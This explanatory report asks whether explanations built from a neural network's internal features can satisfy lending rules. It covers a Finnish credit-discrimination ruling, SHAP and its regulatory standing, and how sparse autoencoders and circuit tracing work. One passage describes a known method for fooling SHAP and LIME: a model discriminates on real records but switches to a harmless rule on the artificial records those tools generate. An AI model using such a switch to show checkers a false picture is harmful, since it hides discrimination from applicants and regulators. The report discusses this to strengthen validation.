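# Can Explanations from a Model's Internal Features Satisfy the Rules for Financial Models?

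## Who must be able to understand a financial model, and why

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, at what price and up to what limit. A credit model uses what the lender knows about an applicant to estimate the risk that the applicant will not repay. For decades these models were simple enough for a trained person to follow the arithmetic, but many newer ones are too complex for that. Rules in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere still require lenders to check their models and, in many cases, to tell people how a decision about them was made. The usual way to explain a complex model is to work from the outside and compute how much each input changed the result; SHAP is the best-known method. Research on the interpretability of neural networks offers an account of what happens inside the network. Whether such an account could satisfy the rules depends first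 on who needs the explanation and what kind of model it covers.

### One refusal, three questions

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked why, the company first replied that it didn't need to justify the decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. It then said it had relied on a score from an outside service that combined data from various databases. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman spent more than a year on the case. The man had no record of missed payments, and nobody had looked at his income. The service had scored him on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, according to how common bad credit records were in each group, and he would have got the loan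 if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

In 2018 a Finnish tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000. In a summary on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the ombudsman called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending and said the procedure was not exceptional.

The applicant was asking about the decision in his own case. A useful answer lists the facts about him that affected it, so that he can dispute a wrong fact or complain if one was used unlawfully. A general description of credit scoring would not have told him that he was refused the loan because of his mother tongue.

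The ombudsman needed documentation of which data went into the system, how the points were set, and how much the score weighed in the final decision. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice from the Finnish data protection authority republished by the EDPB, the EU's board of such authorities, describes another case against the same company, over an upper age limit. The authority ordered the company to tell the complainant the logic of the automated decision, its role in the refusal and its consequences for the complainant. It also found the company's standard notices too vague for applicants to understand the grounds of a decision.

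Before a bank uses a model to assess applicants, people independent enough to object should check whether it works as intended and where it fails. This is called model validation. A validator of the Finnish score would have wanted to know why place of residence should predict repayment, why income was missing, and how well the score worked for people without a credit record. These questions about the whole model belong to the part of validation that supervisors call conceptual soundness, which covers whether the design, assumptions and data make sense for the model's use.

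*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, makes much the same distinction. Global explanations describe a model's overall behaviour and matter more to developers, validators and regulators. Local explanations identify what drove one output and matter more to customers. The Finnish case suggests that an authority also needs a record against which to check what the lender tells it, because it comes in from outside, often years later.

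An explanation that suits one reader may not suit another. A chart of the average effect of age across all applicants may be what a validator needs, but it is useless in a refusal letter. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit FinRegLab drew up with a group of banks, accordingly concludes that no single definition or metric of transparency fits all circumstances. ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that supervisors questioned 13 European banks and found no uniform understanding of explainability among them. At some of the banks, keeping a "human in the loop" meant only that a member of staff would explain the decision to a customer who asked.

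### Two things called a feature

Credit modellers and interpretability researchers mean different things by a model's "features". To a lender, a feature is a piece of data that goes into the model, such as card utilisation (the share of a card limit already in use) or the length of a credit history. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) explains the word as "input variable", which is the clearer term. An input variable has a value in the applicant's file, and the applicant can object that it is wrong.

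A neural network turns input into output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. An internal feature is a direction in those activations that tends to become active for one recognisable concept, and it does not appear in anyone's file. Researchers look for internal features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few internal features out of many thousands. They use SAEs because single neurons often respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, so inspecting neurons one at a time tells a person little, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) explains to readers in finance that if only a few internal features are active for a given input, a person can examine each of them in isolation.

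A network trained on bank transactions might contain an internal feature for wages that arrive a little later each month. The bank never collected that as data, so a researcher would have to notice the pattern, name it and show that the name is accurate.

A third, similar term is "latent features", which FinRegLab uses for the quantities that a neural network's hidden layers compute from the input variables. These are the network's own hidden units, which a sparse autoencoder would decompose.

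### Which models have an inside to explain

The scorecard is the traditional credit model, and usually it is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input variable *x* by a fixed weight *β* and adds up the results, where *p* is the probability of default:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ

The weights are most of the explanation, although they deserve less trust when the input variables are strongly correlated, as credit data often are.

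Boosted trees do not give each input variable a fixed weight. A decision tree sorts applicants into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits, and a boosted model adds up many trees, sometimes thousands, each fitted to the error that the earlier ones left. The effect of one variable can then depend on another. In FinRegLab's example, a recent missed payment may be a much weaker sign of default on an account that the borrower rarely uses than on one in frequent use. Such a model is hard to follow because it has so many branches, but it has no hidden layers and therefore no activations for a sparse autoencoder to decompose.

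Some lenders apply neural networks, which do have hidden layers, to the same tabular data that scorecards use, with one row per applicant and one column per input variable. These lenders may limit the number of layers and the number of input variables that can feed any one hidden unit. A researcher could decompose such a network but would gain little, because every input variable already has a name and the designers have deliberately kept the hidden layers simple.

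There is more to find inside a network when its input is a raw sequence of transactions or a piece of text, because the network then has to build its own summary of the material, and nobody has labelled the parts. Most work with sparse autoencoders has dealt with language models, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) applies the technique to networks trained on sequences of user actions, which resemble payment histories in form. This makes it plausible that the technique would work on transaction models, but doesn't show that it does.

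| Family | Input | Hidden layers | Scope for internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Table of input variables | No | None |
| Boosted trees | Table of input variables | No | None |
| Neural network on tabular data | Table of input variables | Yes, often few | Little |
| Neural network on transaction records | Sequence of payments and other events | Yes | Considerable |
| Language model | Text | Yes | Considerable, if the lender can inspect the activations |

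The condition in the last row matters in practice because a lender that rents a closed model from a provider normally sees only the output. With an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, a lender can run the network on its own machines and record the activations. In the Bank of England's survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of models bought from third parties.

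### What lenders use

Most credit scoring falls in the first two rows of the table. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 13 banks in the European workshops, held between May and August 2025, mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. None used generative AI to score credit, and ECB Banking Supervision lists development time, cost and trustworthiness among their reasons. The sample is small and self-reported, and the supervisors warn against generalising from it.

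The British survey is broader, with 118 firms, and supports the same conclusion. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported AI uses, and transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, made up 10%. These figures date from 2024 and cover all of finance, so they are weak evidence about lending. In April 2026, FinRegLab stated that US banks do not widely use generative AI for underwriting because they doubt they can manage its risks there.

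The clearest exception is Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes the bank's model, nuFormer, a transformer that takes in customers' transactions directly. The software turns each payment into a short string of tokens for its direction (money in or out), its amount (one of 21 bins), its month, day and weekday, and the words of its description. Nubank first trained a 330-million-parameter version of the network to predict the next token in a customer's history. It then trained the network further to predict serious late payment, jointly with a second network that handles 291 conventional input variables, including credit-bureau scores.

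The combination improved AUC by 1.25% over Nubank's boosted trees. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.) The bank considers this about three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade. nuFormer is now used in credit decisions for more than 100 million people in one market.

So transaction models are in production, and a refused applicant may already have been assessed by one. But the combined model still relies heavily on conventional input variables. In a smaller trial, Braithwaite and colleagues found that removing the transformer lowered AUC by 0.96%, while removing the conventional input variables lowered it by 2.83%. An account of the transformer's internal features would therefore explain only part of what nuFormer does. Braithwaite and colleagues also acknowledge that most production systems still compress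 transactions into handcrafted input variables and feed them to models such as boosted trees.

Other firms are following. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting the cash flow of business borrowers, lists Revolut, Visa and the fraud-detection company Featurespace alongside Nubank. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) presents Revolut's family of models, which have 10 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users. The researchers tested the models on credit scoring and other tasks, but only offline, and they published only relative improvements because the absolute figures are commercially sensitive. Visa's model is for payments, not credit, and the company was still working towards full deployment at the time of *TREASURE* (2025).

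Language models seem to be entering business lending indirectly, through loan memos. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), a trade-press article from October, describes banks that let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Even where a conventional model sets the score, a language model that drafts the memo may affect the loan officer's decision, and a validator who looks only at the score would miss that effect.

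### Five ways for an explanation to fail

An explanation can fail in several independent ways, and the three audiences are not equally concerned about each. The first requirement is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation states what actually drove the model's output. Some lenders once fitted a simple linear model to imitate a complex model's predictions, then explained the simple model instead. Their explanations described the wrong model, and FinRegLab now advises against the method for refusal notices. Readers cannot detect this failure from the explanation alone, because a false explanation may be plausible. Testing it requires changing the factor it names and checking whether the output moves as expected. Even then, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

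A specific explanation identifies what counted in the particular case. Svea Ekonomi's second reply, that a scoring service had combined data from various databases, would have applied to anyone the service had scored. A less obvious failure occurs when risk rises at both ends of a scale. A borrower given the reason "number of credit lines" cannot tell whether they have too many or too few.

Lenders rebuild their models from time to time. An explanation is stable under retraining if the same applicant, with the same data, gets essentially the same reasons from the new version as from the old. Suppose a model has two nearly identical inputs: the highest limit on any bank card the applicant may use, and the highest limit on any card for which the applicant is personally liable. Training on a fresh sample may shift the weight from one to the other, which changes the reason in the letter even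 though nothing about the applicant or the risk has changed. A lender can fix this by merging the two into one reason, although the merged reason is less specific.

Whether an explanation is clear depends on who reads it. A validator understands "Delinquency on all trades in last 6 months" because they know that a trade is a credit account, but an applicant may well think it refers to shares. Long explanations are also harder to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view that people can take in only about seven rules at once, far fewer than a complex model contains.

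Finally, an explanation is reproducible if a second party with the same model and data would arrive at the same explanation. An invented scorecard deducts 1 point for each percentage point of card utilisation and adds 5 points for each year of credit history. An applicant has 60% utilisation and 2 years of history. To determine which of these hurt the applicant more, an analyst must compare the applicant with a group, called the reference population. If all applicants average 55% utilisation and 6 years of history, the applicant loses 5 points for utilisation and 20 for short history, so history is the main reason. If approved applicants average 25% and 7 years, a second analyst who compares the applicant with them finds a loss of 35 points for utilisation and 25 for history, so utilisation is the main reason. Both analysts have calculated correctly from the same model. An authority checking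 the lender's explanation therefore needs to know which reference population the lender chose. SHAP values depend on the same choice.

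## SHAP in credit underwriting and how far regulators accept it

SHAP is based on a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in the early 1950s for dividing a sum among players who earned it together. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the rule to machine learning in 2017. In SHAP, the players are a model's input variables, and the sum is the difference between the prediction for one applicant and the average prediction for a reference population.

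### The Shapley formula

For a model with *n* input variables, the SHAP value of variable *j* is

*φ*ⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

*S* is a group of variables other than *j*, and |*S*| is the number of variables in it. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when the variables in *S* take the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the reference population. The second bracket is the change in that prediction when *j* joins the group. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that an analyst who learned the variables one at a time, in random order, would learn exactly those in *S* before *j*. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in the prediction from learning one variable, taken over all possible orders.

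An invented model has two input variables, card utilisation and late payments. It predicts a default risk of 0.10 when the analyst knows neither, 0.18 with utilisation alone, 0.20 with late payments alone and 0.40 with both. Utilisation adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, and SHAP averages the two to get 0.14. Late payments add 0.10 or 0.22, which averages 0.16. The two SHAP values sum to 0.30, the difference between 0.10 and 0.40. On their own, the variables account for 0.08 and 0.10 of that difference. The remaining 0.12 appears only when both are known, and SHAP splits it equally between them.

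Late payments would come first in this applicant's list of reasons. If the lender instead compared the same applicant with a riskier reference population, such as all applicants rather than approved ones, the final prediction would still be 0.40, because the model and the applicant's record are unchanged, but the other three values would change.

| Reference population | Neither known | Utilisation only | Late payments only | Both | SHAP value, utilisation | SHAP value, late payments |
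|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less risky | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Riskier | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Utilisation now ranks first by a wide margin. This can happen if late payments are common in the riskier population, so they do less to set the applicant apart.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports the same reversal in simulated credit-bureau data. Its example applicant has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency makes the largest contribution when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who only just passed, but revolving credit use makes the largest contribution when the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and an average utilisation of 27%.

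Anyone who wants to reproduce a lender's SHAP values also needs to know whether they were calculated on the scale of log odds or probabilities. Many credit models produce log odds, as the scorecard does, and averaging log odds is not the same as averaging probabilities. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, half of the records have log odds of 0 and half have 4. The average log odds is 2, but the log odds of the average probability is 1.05.

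### When input variables are correlated

Most models cannot make a prediction from an incomplete record, so the software must fill in the variables outside *S*. Interventional SHAP draws their values from the reference population regardless of the applicant's values for the variables in *S*. Conditional SHAP draws them only from people who share those values. The two methods give the same result when the variables are independent of one another.

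Variables in credit data are rarely independent. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.35 for anyone with a late payment and 0.05 for everyone else. The data also record whether a debt collector has called, which the model ignores. Exactly the same 20% of people have a late payment and a call. The average prediction is 0.11, so the prediction for an applicant with both is 0.24 above average. Interventional SHAP attributes all 0.24 to the late payment, because changing the call variable never changes the prediction. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.12 to each, because knowing about the call is enough to infer the late payment.

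The interventional version looks safer for a refusal notice, since a lender should not cite a factor its model never used. But it feeds the model records that could not exist. If the software changes utilisation but leaves the card balance and limit alone, the three figures are inconsistent, and the model's output for that record may mean little. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating balance, limit and utilisation as one block. FinRegLab reports that lenders often use an interventional version built for tree models, because research suggests it explains these models more accurately than faster default methods.

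SHAP values are also hard to compute exactly, because ten input variables form 1,024 groups and each added variable doubles the number. Specialised algorithms avoid this for tree models by using the trees' structure, but general-purpose versions have to sample the groups, and too few samples make the values noisy.

### Tests on real credit data

FinRegLab and two economists then at Stanford ran the fullest public test of such tools. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) used US credit bureau records for about 650,000 credit card applicants. They built a logistic regression and a small neural network on 44 input variables, and a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network on all 652. The boosted trees ranked borrowers best, with an AUC of 0.871 against 0.820 for the logistic regression.

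The researchers then took 3,000 applicants to whom the boosted-tree model gave a default risk above 10%, and treated them as refused. Five technology companies named the four input variables that counted most against each applicant, and the research team did the same with four open-source tools. Six of the nine tools used SHAP, and the other three used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions for records close to the applicant's.

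Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the team tested faithfulness indirectly. In the first test, they looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four named variables. If those variables drove the refusal, the model should refuse most of these applicants too. In the second, they changed the four variables in the applicant's favour and counted how many applicants the model then accepted. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four variables picked at random.

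| Test | SHAP, largest positive values | LIME | Random variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: neighbours accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: applicants accepted after the change (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: neighbours accepted (lower is better) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: applicants accepted after the change (higher is better) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

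On the complex models, LIME did little better than chance. It was competitive on the logistic regression, perhaps because a linear approximation suits a nearly linear model. Two of the six SHAP tools ranked variables by absolute size, ignoring the sign, and did clearly worse than the other four on the complex models. A large negative value means the variable helped the applicant, so these two tools can list a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal.

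Even with the good tools, few applicants reached the approval threshold. Changing the four variables lowered predicted risk by about 4 percentage points on average, because a model with hundreds of input variables gives each one little weight. Blattner and Spiess also asked the companies for realistic changes that would lead to approval within a year. For the complex models, the proposed changes often failed unless there were very many of them or they were implausibly large. A SHAP value may therefore identify what counted against an applicant without showing what would get the applicant a loan.

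The wider study also covered discrimination and validation. Some tools found the input variables behind much of the gap between racial groups, but dropping the most important few did not improve fairness significantly and made the predictions worse. Some tools could also explain a good part of the change in a model's behaviour on data from a later period, which is useful to validators.

These were not production models, and the credit bureau had masked the names of some variables, so the team could not test how lenders turn variables into the wording of a notice. The results support SHAP as a way to find relevant input variables, but they do not show whether the finished notice is accurate.

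### How large banks use it

According to FinRegLab's April 2026 framework, which reflects the experience of large US banks, lenders have increasingly moved to Shapley values and now use LIME mostly as a baseline for comparison. For neural networks, they tend to use integrated gradients, a related method that adds up the changes in the output along a straight line from a reference record to the applicant's record. Some have begun to use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for groups of correlated variables.

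By default, many SHAP programs compare the applicant with a random sample of the data used to develop the model. Because a notice has to explain a refusal, many lenders compare the applicant with approved applicants instead, though some use everyone who applied. Others measure how far the applicant fell below the best achievable score, so they don't have to make an adjustment whenever the cut-off moves.

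The lender then adds up the SHAP values of related variables. In FinRegLab's example, the four largest values for one applicant are 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, and all four concern missed payments on bank or store cards. A notice limited to four reasons would list missed payments four times. Added together, they make one reason worth 0.7, which leaves room for high utilisation (0.2), large unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

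To check a reason, a bank can take a real applicant with an excellent record and copy that applicant's values for all the variables behind the reason into the refused applicant's file at once. The score should improve, and the reason should move down the list. The bank repeats this with other good applicants and averages the results. It can also test reasons left off the notice. If changing one of those improves the score more, the list needs review. FinRegLab concedes that this does not establish the true reasons, since related variables may fall under different headings.

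Validators look at SHAP values across many applicants, usually alongside partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one variable rises. A few banks also validate their choice of explanation tool. After launch, some banks track how often each reason appears, because a sudden shift may indicate a change in the applicants or the model's behaviour.

### Objections and replies

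Different tools often give different reasons. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools that Blattner and Spiess tested agreed on an average of only 1.8 of the four variables when applied to the same model and applicant. Two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. Blattner and Spiess attribute much of the disagreement to detail, such as 30-day against 60-day delinquencies. Grouping the variables by the kind of information they carried did raise agreement among the SHAP tools, but only to 2.25 of the four. They also point out that the US notice rules do not generally require different methods to give the same answer.

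Retraining causes a similar problem within a single lender. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when variables are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every variable) all at once. Equally good models can rank two such variables in opposite orders, so a ranking that never changes must be wrong for some of those models. They found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brings reversals below 1% but reports interchangeable variables as tied.

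The theorem concerns a variable's importance across the whole model, although Caraker and colleagues also apply its lesson to refusal notices. The average over 25 models shows a validator which rankings to distrust. It suits a refusal notice less well, because only one model scored the application and the average mostly describes the others. Merging the correlated variables into one reason is often better, provided they describe the same thing.

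An older theorem limits what anyone can infer from a SHAP value alone. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete in a different sense, meaning that the shares add up to the whole difference in the prediction. The methods must also be linear, so that the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of their shares. SHAP is both. The paper shows that two models can give utilisation the same SHAP value even though, near the applicant's own figure, risk rises with utilisation in one and falls in the other. Someone who sees only the SHAP value can therefore do no better than guess whether using a little less credit would lower the predicted risk.

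The lender, however, has the model and can score the changed application. It can also constrain the model during training so that predicted risk never falls as utilisation rises. The theorem therefore weakens advice based on SHAP values more than it weakens a statement of what counted in the decision, and US notices do not have to include advice.

A dishonest lender can manipulate SHAP explanations to hide discrimination. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to fool both LIME and SHAP by exploiting the artificial records that these tools create. They built a system that discriminated on real records but switched to a harmless rule on records it classified as artificial, so the explanations pointed to the harmless rule. A validator with access to the code could find the switch, and a comparison of decisions on real applications could expose the discrimination. An authority that received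 only the lender's SHAP values would probably miss both. A lender can also skew the explanations without such a switch, by trying several defensible reference populations and keeping the one that produces the least awkward reasons.

The most recent criticism concerns effects that several variables produce together. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed choosing reasons with Baseline Shapley, a version that compares the applicant with a single reference record. The bank later applied for a patent. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, November 2026) examines the procedure using a hypothetical applicant. A short credit history and high utilisation raise this applicant's log odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Delinquency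 independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The Shapley formula assigns 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. If the utilisation figure were wrong, correcting it alone would remove the full 4, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

A bank would notice this if it ran FinRegLab's check on the reasons left off the notice, because changing utilisation would help more than changing either named factor. But ranking reasons by that check can also miss factors that matter. Suppose the model adds a single penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify its treatment of joint effects by the purpose of the notice, and they offer no formula to replace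 Shapley's. They are more definite about the reference record, favouring one close to the approval threshold because the applicant needs to know where the application fell short of passing. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every variable.

### Approval and tolerance

Saying that regulators have "accepted" SHAP may mean that a rule or official statement approves it, or only that examiners have let banks use it. The US evidence for formal approval is weak. FinRegLab states that neither of the two statutes behind refusal notices, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, dictates how lenders identify their reasons. The official commentary on ECOA describes two ways of comparing an applicant with others and allows other methods that produce substantially similar results. Lenders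 can argue that SHAP is such a method, but whether it qualifies depends on how they apply it, including which reference population they choose. This is not a safe harbour, which would protect a lender merely for using a named technique.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the notice rules, acknowledged that lenders use secondary techniques to explain complex models and reminded them to validate the accuracy of those explanations. According to Blattner and Spiess, it did not specify which methods were appropriate for checking that accuracy. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with much other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues note that lenders must still give accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed official commentary on such techniques without approving SHAP.

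The banks behind FinRegLab's framework met in a working group convened under a programme of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. However, an endnote says that the framework does not necessarily represent the OCC's views and that the federal government does not endorse it. The participating banks do not necessarily endorse every technique in it either. The Bank for International Settlements has also commented on explainability tools, but its papers do not authorise banks to use them.

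It is more plausible that regulators tolerate SHAP. Large, closely supervised banks describe using Shapley values both for notices and in validation, so their examiners have probably come across them. But US bank examination reports are confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether examiners studied a bank's method and were satisfied, asked for changes, or did not look closely. One bank's experience also would not carry over to another with a different model or reference population. FinRegLab advises each lender to test its chosen method and be able to show that it produces accurate reasons.

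The US statutes prescribe no method, so a lender could in principle use internal features instead of SHAP to work out why a network refused someone. But SHAP has a practical advantage because its values already refer to data that the applicant can dispute. A lender using internal features would first have to trace each of them back to such data.

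## How sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing explain an output

Suppose a lender's neural network processes six months of an applicant's bank transactions and returns a high risk score. A sparse autoencoder breaks the network's activations into parts that a person can name. Circuit tracing links the transactions to these parts, the parts to one another, and the parts to the score.

### More concepts than neurons

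A network usually has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. The leading explanation for how it does this is superposition, in which each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations (a pattern across many neurons) and the directions of different concepts overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic formalised the idea in 2022. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps do little harm when each input contains only a few concepts, but they explain why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things.

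In an invented network with a layer of two neurons, the concept "overdrawn after payday" has the direction (1, 0), and "gambling merchants" has (0.6, 0.8). If an applicant's record contains overdrafts at strength 2 and gambling at strength 1, the neurons' combined values are 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The first neuron's 2.6 includes 0.6 from gambling, so using that neuron to measure overdrafts would overstate them.

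### Inside a sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, estimates how strongly each internal feature is present:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

Here *x* is the list of activations and *h* is the list of feature strengths. The matrix W_enc has one row of weights per feature, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero.

The applicant's true activation is (2.8, 0.9), slightly more than the two concepts account for. Suppose the encoder's weights are (1, −0.75) for overdrafts and (0, 1.25) for gambling, with a constant of −0.125 for each. The strength of the overdraft feature is 2.8 − 0.675 − 0.125 = 2, and the strength of the gambling feature is 1.125 − 0.125 = 1. The weight of −0.75 removes the part of the first neuron's value that came from gambling. A third feature, "regular savings", has weights (−1, 0.5) and the same constant. Its result is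 −2.475, which ReLU turns into zero. The autoencoder has three features for two neurons, and only two of the features are active for this applicant.

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x′ = W_dec h

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the result is (2.6, 0.8), which misses the true activation by (0.2, 0.1). Training adjusts both matrices over a large collection of activations to minimise

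L = ‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error, here 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The second term is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant *α*, which the researcher sets, and it leads the training towards explanations that use few features. The lender's network does not change during this training.

The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. Strengths of 2.125 and 1.125 would rebuild the applicant's activation perfectly, but if *α* is 0.4, their loss is 0.4 × 3.25 = 1.30. Strengths of 2 and 1 have a lower loss, 0.05 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.25, so training moves the strengths toward this less accurate answer. Some newer designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder, for example, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features, setting the rest to zero.

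Suppose the network computes its risk score from this layer with weights (0.5, 0.25). The true activation gives a score of 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 1.625. Overdrafts contribute 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and gambling contributes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5. The remaining 0.125, about 8% of the score, comes from the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. In this small example, that part is more of the same two concepts. In a real network, it may contain a concept for which the autoencoder has no feature, and we can't tell from the size of the remainder what that concept is.

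### How a feature gets its name

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To label a feature, researchers usually run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask another language model what they have in common. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Barclays analysts Tatsat and Shater (2025), gives "references to London" as an example of a label. For a transaction model, researchers would collect stretches of customers' payment histories instead of text passages.

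Such labels can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but they also made mistakes themselves. When they studied how a model adds two numbers, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could discover the error because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Nobody can test a feature on every possible payment history, so a similar error could go unnoticed. For example, a feature labelled "gambling merchants" might really respond to late-night payments, if most such payments in the sample happened to be bets.

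*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* reverses the procedure by starting with a list of 46 economic topics. The researchers had a language model write texts about each topic, then assigned features to the topics whose texts activated them most strongly and selectively. This reduced 131,072 general-purpose features to 7,278 relevant ones. The method saves a lot of work, but it can only find features related to the listed topics. A bank that listed income, debt and gambling would not discover a feature that tracked applicants' religion through their donations.

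A newer approach describes activations in words instead of using a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions became more informative during training. A close match is evidence that the description carries much of the information in the activation, but the model being explained may not have used that information to produce its output.

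### Testing whether a feature matters

To test whether a feature affected an output, a researcher changes the feature's strength and reruns the rest of the network. Setting the strength to zero is called ablation, and changing it to another value is called steering. In the invented example, ablating "gambling merchants" subtracts (0.6, 0.8) from the true activation and leaves (2.2, 0.1). The score falls from 1.625 to 1.125, a drop equal to the 0.5 that the feature contributed.

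When a score is a simple weighted sum, a prediction of how a change will affect it is almost certain to be right. In a deep network, later layers may amplify or cancel a change to an activation, so testing the prediction can show that the explanation is wrong.

In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that looked alike but had different effects. Both were active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Both looked like "green" features, as they were active in similar texts and promoted similar words. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for colour codes in web design. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

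The same researchers tested whether a language model could pick out the feature that mattered from groups of three to five similar ones. They scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last). Given only the texts that activated each feature most, the model scored 0.457, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding the words that each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The test covered only ten groups, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that labels alone are a poor guide to what caused an output.

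Ablating features one at a time, like correcting input variables one at a time, can miss a feature's role when another feature would have had the same effect. Researchers therefore need to ablate features in groups as well as singly.

Steering is also a way to check a feature's label. *Brain Scan* gave a model the same neutral prompt, which asked for three economic concepts, while strengthening the features for one topic at a time. Strengthening the "Derivatives" features produced words such as "option" and "call".

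### From features to circuits

The contributions of 1.0 and 0.5 explain only the last step in computing the score. To explain why the network detected overdrafts and gambling in the record, an analyst has to trace the computation back through earlier layers.

A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, for example from a salary payment to a later overdraft fee. MLP layers then process the information at each position. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations before or after an MLP layer, but not how the layer computes its output. A transcoder also has an encoder, a decoder and a small number of active features, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and follow the computation through its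 features.

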